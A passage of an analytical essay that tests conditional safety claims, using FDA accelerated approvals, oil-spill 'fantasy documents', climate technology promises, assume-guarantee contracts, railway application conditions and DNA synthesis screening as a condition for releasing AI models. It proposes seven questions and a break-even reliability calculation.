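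Much of the gap comes from *progression-free survival*, the time before a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Of the 48 conversions in the larger sample, 21 relied on it, 19 on overall survival and seven on how tumours responded. One was granted despite a negative trial. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, so in those 21 cases the FDA accepted one surrogate as confirmation of another. It predicts longer life only weakly or moderately well, according to Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

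This is reasonable to defend, because patients with slower cancers often go on to other treatments, which makes it hard to tell whether the first drug lengthened their lives. Five years may also be too short to find out, so the 43% could rise. But Cliff points out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

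Naci and colleagues counted patients instead of approvals. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received drugs early under 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17% took one for a use it later withdrew. Only 45% took a drug shown in trials to extend survival.

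Withdrawal can take years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals*, a study of American and Chinese approvals, counted 31 withdrawn American cancer approvals by August 2025. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that the 23 based on trials without a comparison group took an average of five years to be withdrawn, and the slowest took more than ten. However, Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period they studied.

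Many confirmatory trials are also late, but most are not late by much. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, found that 24 requirements were past their original due dates in January 2026, by a median of about 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was almost five years.

The FDA also required a follow-up safety study of Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. It had approved the drug in 2021, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The study was supposed to enroll 300 patients and look for liver damage, among other harms. By the autumn of 2025 only 21 had enrolled, according to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April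 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval.

Tavneos may be unusual. A study described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) found that companies had completed the required or promised follow-up for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it examined. This is consistent with Hilzenrath's report that many studies are behind schedule, because a late study can still finish. A completed study may also show that the drug doesn't work, so the completion rate doesn't measure how many drugs were shown to work.

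None of these figures gives the odds for a waste repository or for AI alignment. Drug companies know how to run a trial, they can pay for it themselves, and the FDA can take the drug off the market if the result is bad. Most of the eight cases lacked at least one of these advantages, so the odds of meeting their conditions may well be worse.

### Requiring the trial to start first

A confirmatory trial usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, sometimes a placebo. Once patients can get the drug from their own doctors, they have less reason to join. A company that is already selling the drug may also have little incentive to finish the trial quickly, since it could show that the drug doesn't work.

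In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a trial be under way before approval. The draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency plans to use this power. A trial generally counts as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is making enough progress to suggest that it will finish on time. If the FDA imposes the requirement, it does not intend to approve the drug until the trial is under way. If it expects enrolment to be especially difficult after approval, it may ask for every patient to be enrolled first.

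The law also lets the FDA set enrolment targets and requires companies to report progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster process. The guidance allows exceptions, for example for some very rare diseases or when a trial has to wait for an outbreak.

This condition must be met before approval, but a company can meet it by starting to test the drug, before anyone knows whether it works. Patients still take some drugs that will turn out to be useless, though probably for less time. Conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it started later, according to FDA data reported in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

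Some of that difference is a head start, since time is counted only from approval. The drugs themselves may also explain some of it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted and found that trials of the drugs with the largest benefits tended to finish soonest. The study advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign.

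As an invented example, suppose that 60% of new drugs work, and that 80% of those finish their trials within four years, compared with 40% of the drugs that don't work. Of every 100 drugs, 12 that work and 24 that don't would still have unfinished trials after four years. A drug with an unfinished trial would then have a one in three chance of working, down from 60% at approval, so a regulator should become less confident in a drug as the delay continues.

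The law's first results look encouraging. In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to 11 new drugs, and all but one appear to have had confirmatory trials at least under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. It is too early to know whether these trials will finish on time.

### Plans written to reassure

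The sociologist Lee Clarke offers one explanation of why people accept conditions that nobody is likely to meet. He went to Alaska to study the response to the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, and came to call the oil industry's spill plans *fantasy documents*. Such plans promise more than anyone can deliver and serve mainly to convince people that experts are in control.

The industry said it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* examines its figures for a spill of 4,000 barrels, or 168,000 gallons. By those figures, skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels and workers would recover another 1,500 from the shore, for a total of 62.5% of the oil. Most of the rest would evaporate or disperse. Clarke says that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20%.

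The planners based these numbers on assumptions that were reasonable for small spills in sheltered water, but applied them to large spills at sea. Similarly, electricity companies based their plans for evacuating people after a nuclear accident on their experience with storms, as Guillén (2001) explains in a review of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*. The EPA also relied on one small harvest of StarLink corn when it allowed planting on a much larger scale.

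Clarke thinks such plans come out of conflict among companies, regulators, courts and protest groups, each of which wants to see a plan, and are not simply a trick by the powerful. The American findings on nuclear waste arose in a similar way, since the regulator wrote them in response to a court. They were less of a fantasy than the oil plans, though, because engineers do know how to build a repository.

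The evidence for this account is about a dozen detailed cases, including a Postal Service plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. They show that fantasy documents exist and how organizations come to write them, but not how common they are among safety plans. Clarke himself describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

Guillén mainly objects that Clarke wavers over what the documents do. In some passages they seem to have no effect, because the organization carries on as before. In others they make people less vigilant and less interested in prevention. Guillén suspects the second is right but wants better evidence. The difference matters because a plan that people believe in can increase the risk, not just fail to reduce it.

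Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that organizations often produce lists of lessons to prove that somebody has "done something", and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned from them. The American nuclear regulator, however, did make real changes after Three Mile Island.

### Climate targets and promised technologies

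Clarke's account is about organizations that say they are ready for a disaster. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, describe how promises of future technology can make it easier to put off action now. They divide international climate policy into five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal:

| Summit | How policymakers stated the goal | Technologies that were supposed to help |
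|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilize greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, early plans for carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture at fossil fuel plants |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Burning plants for energy and burying the carbon |
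| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More ways to remove carbon from the air |

*Carbon capture and storage* means trapping carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and burying it. If the station burns plants, which took the carbon out of the air as they grew, the process could in principle remove more carbon than it emits. When McLaren and Markusson wrote, both methods were still negligible in practice.

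The promises entered policy through computer models that calculate the cheapest way to reach a climate target. These models *discount* future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. At a hypothetical discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in 50 years counts as only about $17 today. Provided the removal technology works, that is cheaper than cutting a tonne now for $50, so the lowest-cost plan has slower cuts in the near term. If emissions keep rising, the target soon becomes impossible to meet without the technology, which was originally an option for saving money.

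Carbon capture also helped justify new sources of emissions. Some fossil fuel power stations went ahead partly on the promise that they were "CCS-ready", meaning their owners could add carbon capture later. McLaren and Markusson say capture got little further than research facilities in those years.

They accept that scientists and modellers may have made these promises in good faith, and that the delay may have become clear only afterwards. But they argue that each promise made cautious policies look adequate and left future generations and people in poorer countries to bear the risk.

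Their evidence is a history, with national examples mostly from the United Kingdom. It shows that promises coincided with delay, but governments might have delayed just as long without the promises, because cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular. The history also includes little about solar panels and wind turbines, which became far cheaper over the same period and now supply a good deal of electricity, so people who bet on them in the 1990s were right.

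McLaren and Markusson also anticipate the objection that, after so much delay, the world needs inventive technologies more than ever. They answer that each new idea competes with existing ones for money and weakens the sense of urgency. They may be right, and that is a reason to leave a promised technology out of the calculation until it works, but governments can do that and still fund the research.

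### When early optimism is justified

Accelerated approval is the best evidence here that going ahead early can be right. ICER's *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) credits it with bringing patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it otherwise would have. If the FDA had always waited for the confirmatory trial, some of those patients would have died before the drugs were approved.

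Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave Medicare patients 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain, while most added little or nothing to survival. Because nobody could have been sure beforehand which three would matter most, a few large successes can justify a policy of early approval even if many individual approvals fail.

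The bet is easier to defend for these drugs than for nuclear waste or the climate. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug bears much of the risk and also stands to gain, whereas people living near stored waste centuries from now have no say in the decision. The FDA can also stop sales if a trial fails, although this does not undo the harm patients have already suffered. Carbon dioxide is hard to remove once it is in the air.

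Optimism can also motivate work on an unsolved problem without being treated as permission to proceed before it is solved. The confidence of the scientists at Asilomar gave Curtiss and others a reason to start work on a safer bacterium, but the riskier experiments still had to wait until it was ready.

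## Tests for judging a conditional safety claim

Seven questions help to distinguish a conditional reassurance that people can rely on from one that leaves the danger unchanged. They are drawn from the eight cases rather than from an established checklist, and nobody has tested whether asking them helps people judge risks better.

1. *Is the condition specific enough to fail?* If no event could count against a condition, nobody can check it. The American nuclear regulator's forecast reached that point in 2010, when it began to expect a repository "when necessary".
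2. *Does a named party have both the power and the duty to meet it?* A party with the power but no duty may have better things to do, and a party with only the duty can't help. California's utilities had to wait for a repository that only the federal government could open.
3. *What evidence shows that it holds, or will hold in time?* A speaker's confidence is weak evidence, and so is success on a much smaller scale. The EPA relied on one small harvest when it let StarLink corn expand.
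4. *Does the go-ahead wait for it?* Once people depend on a technology, stopping it is expensive, and the pressure to accept poor evidence grows. Biologists avoided this by holding back their riskier experiments until they had a weakened host.
5. *Has anyone assessed what happens if it fails, and can people undo the harm?* Most of the risk may lie there, as it could with mirror bacteria, which nobody would know how to recall.
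6. *Is the condition easier to meet than the original problem was to solve?* If it isn't, the speaker has only restated the problem, which is roughly what "safe provided it is aligned" does for superintelligence.
7. *Does the speaker keep the condition when summarizing and acting?* A condition in a technical report does little good if the licence or the press release leaves it out. SwedPower announced in 1986 that the utilities had proved they could dispose of their waste safely, 23 years before Sweden chose a site.

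One bad answer doesn't always invalidate a claim. Dry casks, for example, make the lack of an American repository tolerable for at least several decades. A bad answer about the consequences of failure is harder to offset with good answers to the other questions.

All seven questions concern the condition. Someone also has to check the other half of the claim, that the technology would be safe if the condition held. Some states thought dicamba would not be safe even if its condition were met.

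### Assumptions and guarantees

Software and hardware engineers have a strict way of writing conditional claims, called an *assume-guarantee contract*. *Pacti* (2023), a paper on using these contracts in system design, defines one as a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if it delivers G whenever its surroundings satisfy A.

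Suppose a train's brake controller guarantees to stop the train within 800 metres, assuming that its speed reading is accurate to within 2 km/h. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a contract as satisfied in any situation where its assumption is false or its guarantee holds. If the speed reading is off by 10 km/h, the controller therefore satisfies its contract even if it never brakes. Any component would satisfy a contract whose assumption can never hold.

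Engineers guard against this by checking the assumption separately. According to *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), a contract is *compatible* if at least one possible environment would satisfy its assumptions, and people may use the component only in such an environment. The compatibility check catches assumptions that no possible environment could satisfy, but it doesn't establish that the train's speed reading is accurate.

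Contracts also let us follow a condition through a system. Suppose the speed sensor guarantees accuracy to within 2 km/h if the wheels are not slipping. Connecting the sensor to the controller gives a new contract for the pair, which guarantees that the train stops within 800 metres if the wheels are not slipping. The sensor meets the condition about the speed reading, so that condition disappears. The condition about the wheels remains, and somebody still has to deal with slipping caused by wet leaves on the line. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) deals with computing combined contracts like this one, including removing details, such as the speed reading, that only describe how the parts connect.

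In the same theory, one contract improves on, or *refines*, another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A controller that tolerates an error of 5 km/h and stops the train in 700 metres refines the original, so engineers could substitute it anywhere. If it tolerated a larger error but needed 900 metres to stop, neither contract would refine the other. To choose between them, engineers would have to estimate how often sensors go wrong and how much the extra distance matters. Most real substitutions of one safety condition for another involve this kind of trade-off.

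In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that engineers cannot confirm a contract's assumptions about a component's environment until they know what that environment will be. They propose verifying the component in advance, then adding software that monitors for broken assumptions while the component runs. Because the monitor may receive its inputs in a different format, they also verify beforehand that its alarms would correspond to real violations. Such a monitor could tell a driver that the wheels are slipping, but whether the warning prevents an accident depends on how much track is left.

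### Application conditions on the railways

Railway signalling suppliers put the conditions on their safety claims in writing. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), which replaced the 2018 edition in May, is the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling systems. It covers both generic products and systems built for a specific use. The supplier of a generic product often doesn't know which line it will be used on, so it can't promise safety outright. Instead, it gives the operator a list of *safety-related application conditions*, which anyone using the product must meet. An invented example is "Test the backup battery every six months."

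This practice deals well with several of the seven questions. The supplier writes down the conditions and who must meet them, and the operator is supposed to produce evidence of having met them. But *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009), which describes how the signalling company Thales managed its conditions, lists several ways the practice can go wrong. Conditions on one part can take a lot of work to meet in the whole system, or restrict the operator so heavily that the product is hard to use. Large numbers of conditions are hard to manage. An ambiguous condition can create a hazard of its own, because the operator may never take the measure the supplier had in mind.

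The more conditions a safety claim depends on, the less likely it is that all of them will be met. If an operator has a 99.5% chance of meeting any one condition (an invented figure) and the chances are independent, it has about a 95% chance of meeting all of ten conditions but only about a 61% chance of meeting all of a hundred. Some lapses would be harmless, and a good operator would find many lapses on inspection. Still, a supplier that can design a hazard out of its product should usually do that instead of adding another condition.

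Suppliers may be tempted to write a condition rather than redesign a circuit, since the condition costs less and puts the operator at fault if something goes wrong. The dicamba label grew in much the same way, as each edition added instructions for farmers who had struggled to follow the previous one.

### How reliable a condition has to be

How good the evidence for a condition needs to be depends on what failure would do. The risk formula can be turned round to find the lowest acceptable reliability. Take the chemical plant from earlier, where the chance of a serious leak is 0.1% if the filter works and 20% if it doesn't, and suppose that the plant's neighbours would tolerate a total chance of 1%. If *f* is the chance that the filter fails, the plant is acceptable when

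(1 − *f*) × 0.1% + *f* × 20% ≤ 1%

Collecting the terms in *f* gives

0.1% + *f* × 19.9% ≤ 1%

so that

*f* ≤ 0.9 / 19.9 ≈ 4.5%

The filter may fail at most about 4.5% of the time, which means that it has to work at least 95.5% of the time. The engineers in the original example gave it 90%, which is well short. Even 95% would narrowly miss. In general,

highest acceptable chance of failure = (tolerable total − harm if X holds) / (harm if X fails − harm if X holds)

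The table keeps the risk at 0.1% if the condition holds and changes the other two numbers, all of them invented.

| Risk if the condition fails | Tolerable total | Condition may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 47% |

At the extremes, the condition hardly matters. If people will only tolerate a risk below 0.1%, no filter is good enough, because the plant is too dangerous even when the filter works. If the risk with a broken filter is below 1%, the plant is acceptable without a filter.

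The break-even figure also determines how much testing a claim needs. To be 95% confident that a type of filter fails less than 4.5% of the time, engineers would have to test 65 filters without a failure, so a dozen successful tests, though encouraging, would be far too few.

Some conditions, such as Congress opening a waste repository, can't be tested in 65 trials. A listener can still ask the speaker whether the chance of success is above the break-even figure, and why, then check the answer against experience elsewhere. For example, only 63% of the older accelerated approvals for cancer drugs had become regular approvals. Anyone who claims a 95% chance for a condition that nobody has ever met should have a very good reason.

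### An example: AI models and DNA suppliers

An AI company might say that its models are safe to release, even though they contain a lot of information about biology, provided DNA suppliers screen their orders. The worry is that a model could give a malicious person the knowledge to make a biological weapon. That person would usually still need custom DNA, which researchers routinely order online. To screen an order, a supplier checks whether the requested sequence is linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer is legitimate.

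The seriousness of the threat is disputed. An open letter of June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialties. But the signers, who include the heads of major AI laboratories, call the evidence on what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

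As worded, the company's condition is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how many suppliers have to screen or how well. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that helped organize the letter, proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Anyone with access to the results could check whether suppliers had met these targets.

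IFP based the 80% on a model of how attackers might behave. In the model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60% screen, and it becomes substantial at about 70 to 80%. Any such model is rough, but if this one is even approximately right, the company can't treat each new supplier that screens as a proportional gain in safety.

Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids, not the AI company, control whether the condition is met, and for most of the past two decades they had at most a moral duty to screen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a series of reactive steps by government and private organizations, which began after researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary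 safeguards. The US health department's guidance only recommends screening.

The government went further on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarizes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must use a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

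The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may choose to screen everyone because they serve both kinds of customer, but nothing requires them to. A later administration could revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

Congress could extend the duty to everyone. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a January 2026 Senate bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis companies. The House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

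Other governments are moving in the same direction. The European Commission proposed a biotech act in December 2025 that includes screening and reporting duties (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). By June 2026, New Zealand had introduced legislation and the United Kingdom had made mandatory screening a priority. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already upgraded its screening because customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

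Many of the largest suppliers screen today, but it is doubtful that enough suppliers do. IFP concludes that voluntary measures have not produced the coverage or quality needed. It cites several tests of suppliers, most of them unpublished, and acknowledges that researchers hotly debated the methods of one published in 2025.

A claim about coverage should specify whether it means the share of companies or the share of the market. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the market at 55%. Both figures can be right if American companies are larger than average, so a rule covering every American supplier could reach over half of the market but only a quarter of the companies.

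Evidence about DNA suppliers' screening will improve. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers used to vouch mainly for themselves. NIST will now set standards, verify screening services against them, and test suppliers. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and AI companies are releasing models now. The safety of these releases doesn't depend on DNA suppliers alone, because the companies have other safeguards, such as the filters on biological weapons requests that Anthropic has been trying to break. A company that did rely on screening could enforce the condition by holding back a model until independent tests showed that enough suppliers met the standard.

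The consequences of failure could be extreme. IFP is worried about an engineered pandemic, and COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded, and nobody can undo a pandemic. IFP also reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but AI could make this more likely by making the necessary knowledge easier to get.

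According to IFP, a British analysis found that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. This is a good argument for screening, but it doesn't measure how much risk would remain if an AI company released a model and screening failed.

The company's claim does best on the test of whether the condition is easier to meet than the original problem is to solve. Teaching a model to help every honest biologist and no dishonest one is very hard, partly because the two may ask similar questions. Getting about 200 companies to check their orders is a more ordinary task. IFP and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which governments could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Free screening software exists, and a study IFP cites found that AI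 assistance cut the cost of customer checks from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer with no loss of accuracy.

This is progress on part of the problem, much as basing a cipher on factoring is. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that runs a programme on DNA security, supports the new American policy and is optimistic about screening. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that screening could at some point become "less robust than we previously hoped", and that they would then change their priorities. A company that relied on screening would need to recheck whether its condition held with each generation of models.

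A summary can easily drop the condition. For example, "The United States now requires DNA screening" leaves out that the new rule covers only federally funded buyers and is not yet fully in force. Some AI executives, including Sam Altman, have publicly asked Congress to make screening mandatory, which is a sensible way to treat a condition that other people have to meet. An executive who asked for the law and then released models as if Congress had already passed it would be inconsistent.

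In late 2026, then, the company could not soundly claim that suppliers' screening made its models safe to release. It could say that screening makes releasing them less risky, and would do so more reliably if the law covered every buyer. The company would still need its own safeguards and a separate argument about any harm that doesn't require custom DNA.

### How people can misuse the questions

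Opponents of a technology can use these questions to demand a standard of proof that no technology could meet, as a strict reading of Sweden's "absolutely safe" would have done. Asking opponents in advance what evidence would change their minds usually shows whether they are doing this. Some may answer that no evidence would, because the possible harm is too great. That is a legitimate position on superintelligence or mirror bacteria, but people who hold it should argue openly for a ban instead of asking for more tests.

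A related mistake is to dismiss a safeguard because it is incomplete. Critics of DNA screening sometimes argue that one supplier that doesn't screen makes all the others' screening useless. IFP counters with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. Screening can likewise be useful without stopping every attack, though a car thief is probably easier to deter than someone planning a biological attack, and IFP's own model shows little benefit until most suppliers screen.

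The tolerable total in the break-even calculation should also depend partly on the risks of doing without the technology, which people can forget to ask about. Suppose the chemical plant with the doubtful filter would replace an old plant with a 3% chance of a serious leak. If the filter is 90% reliable, the new plant's total risk is 2.09%, which fails the 1% standard but is still lower than the old plant's risk. The filter could fail up to 14.6% of the time before the new plant became riskier than the old one. The owner should still improve the filter, but delaying the plant until the filter was perfect would leave the neighbours at greater risk in the meantime.

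Synthetic DNA has sped up vaccine development, and burdensome checks on orders could slow that work or favour large suppliers over small ones. AEI finds the second worry largely unpersuasive because the market is competitive and screening tools are cheap, while Hopkins lists industry capture of the rules as a risk to manage. A government that mandates screening should measure the delays it causes legitimate researchers as well as the dangerous orders it stops.

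Alternatives have conditions too. A ban protects people provided that everyone obeys it, and cancelling a reactor helps the climate provided that the utility doesn't burn gas instead. People who apply the seven questions only to technologies they dislike will find many problems, but may never notice that their preferred option would do no better.

Developers can also abuse the questions by choosing a condition that is easy to meet. For example, a company might promise to release its model only after three vice-presidents attend a safety meeting. The condition is specific, the company can meet it, the minutes would show whether it had been met, and the company would hold the release until then. The promise would satisfy most of the seven questions without making the model any safer.
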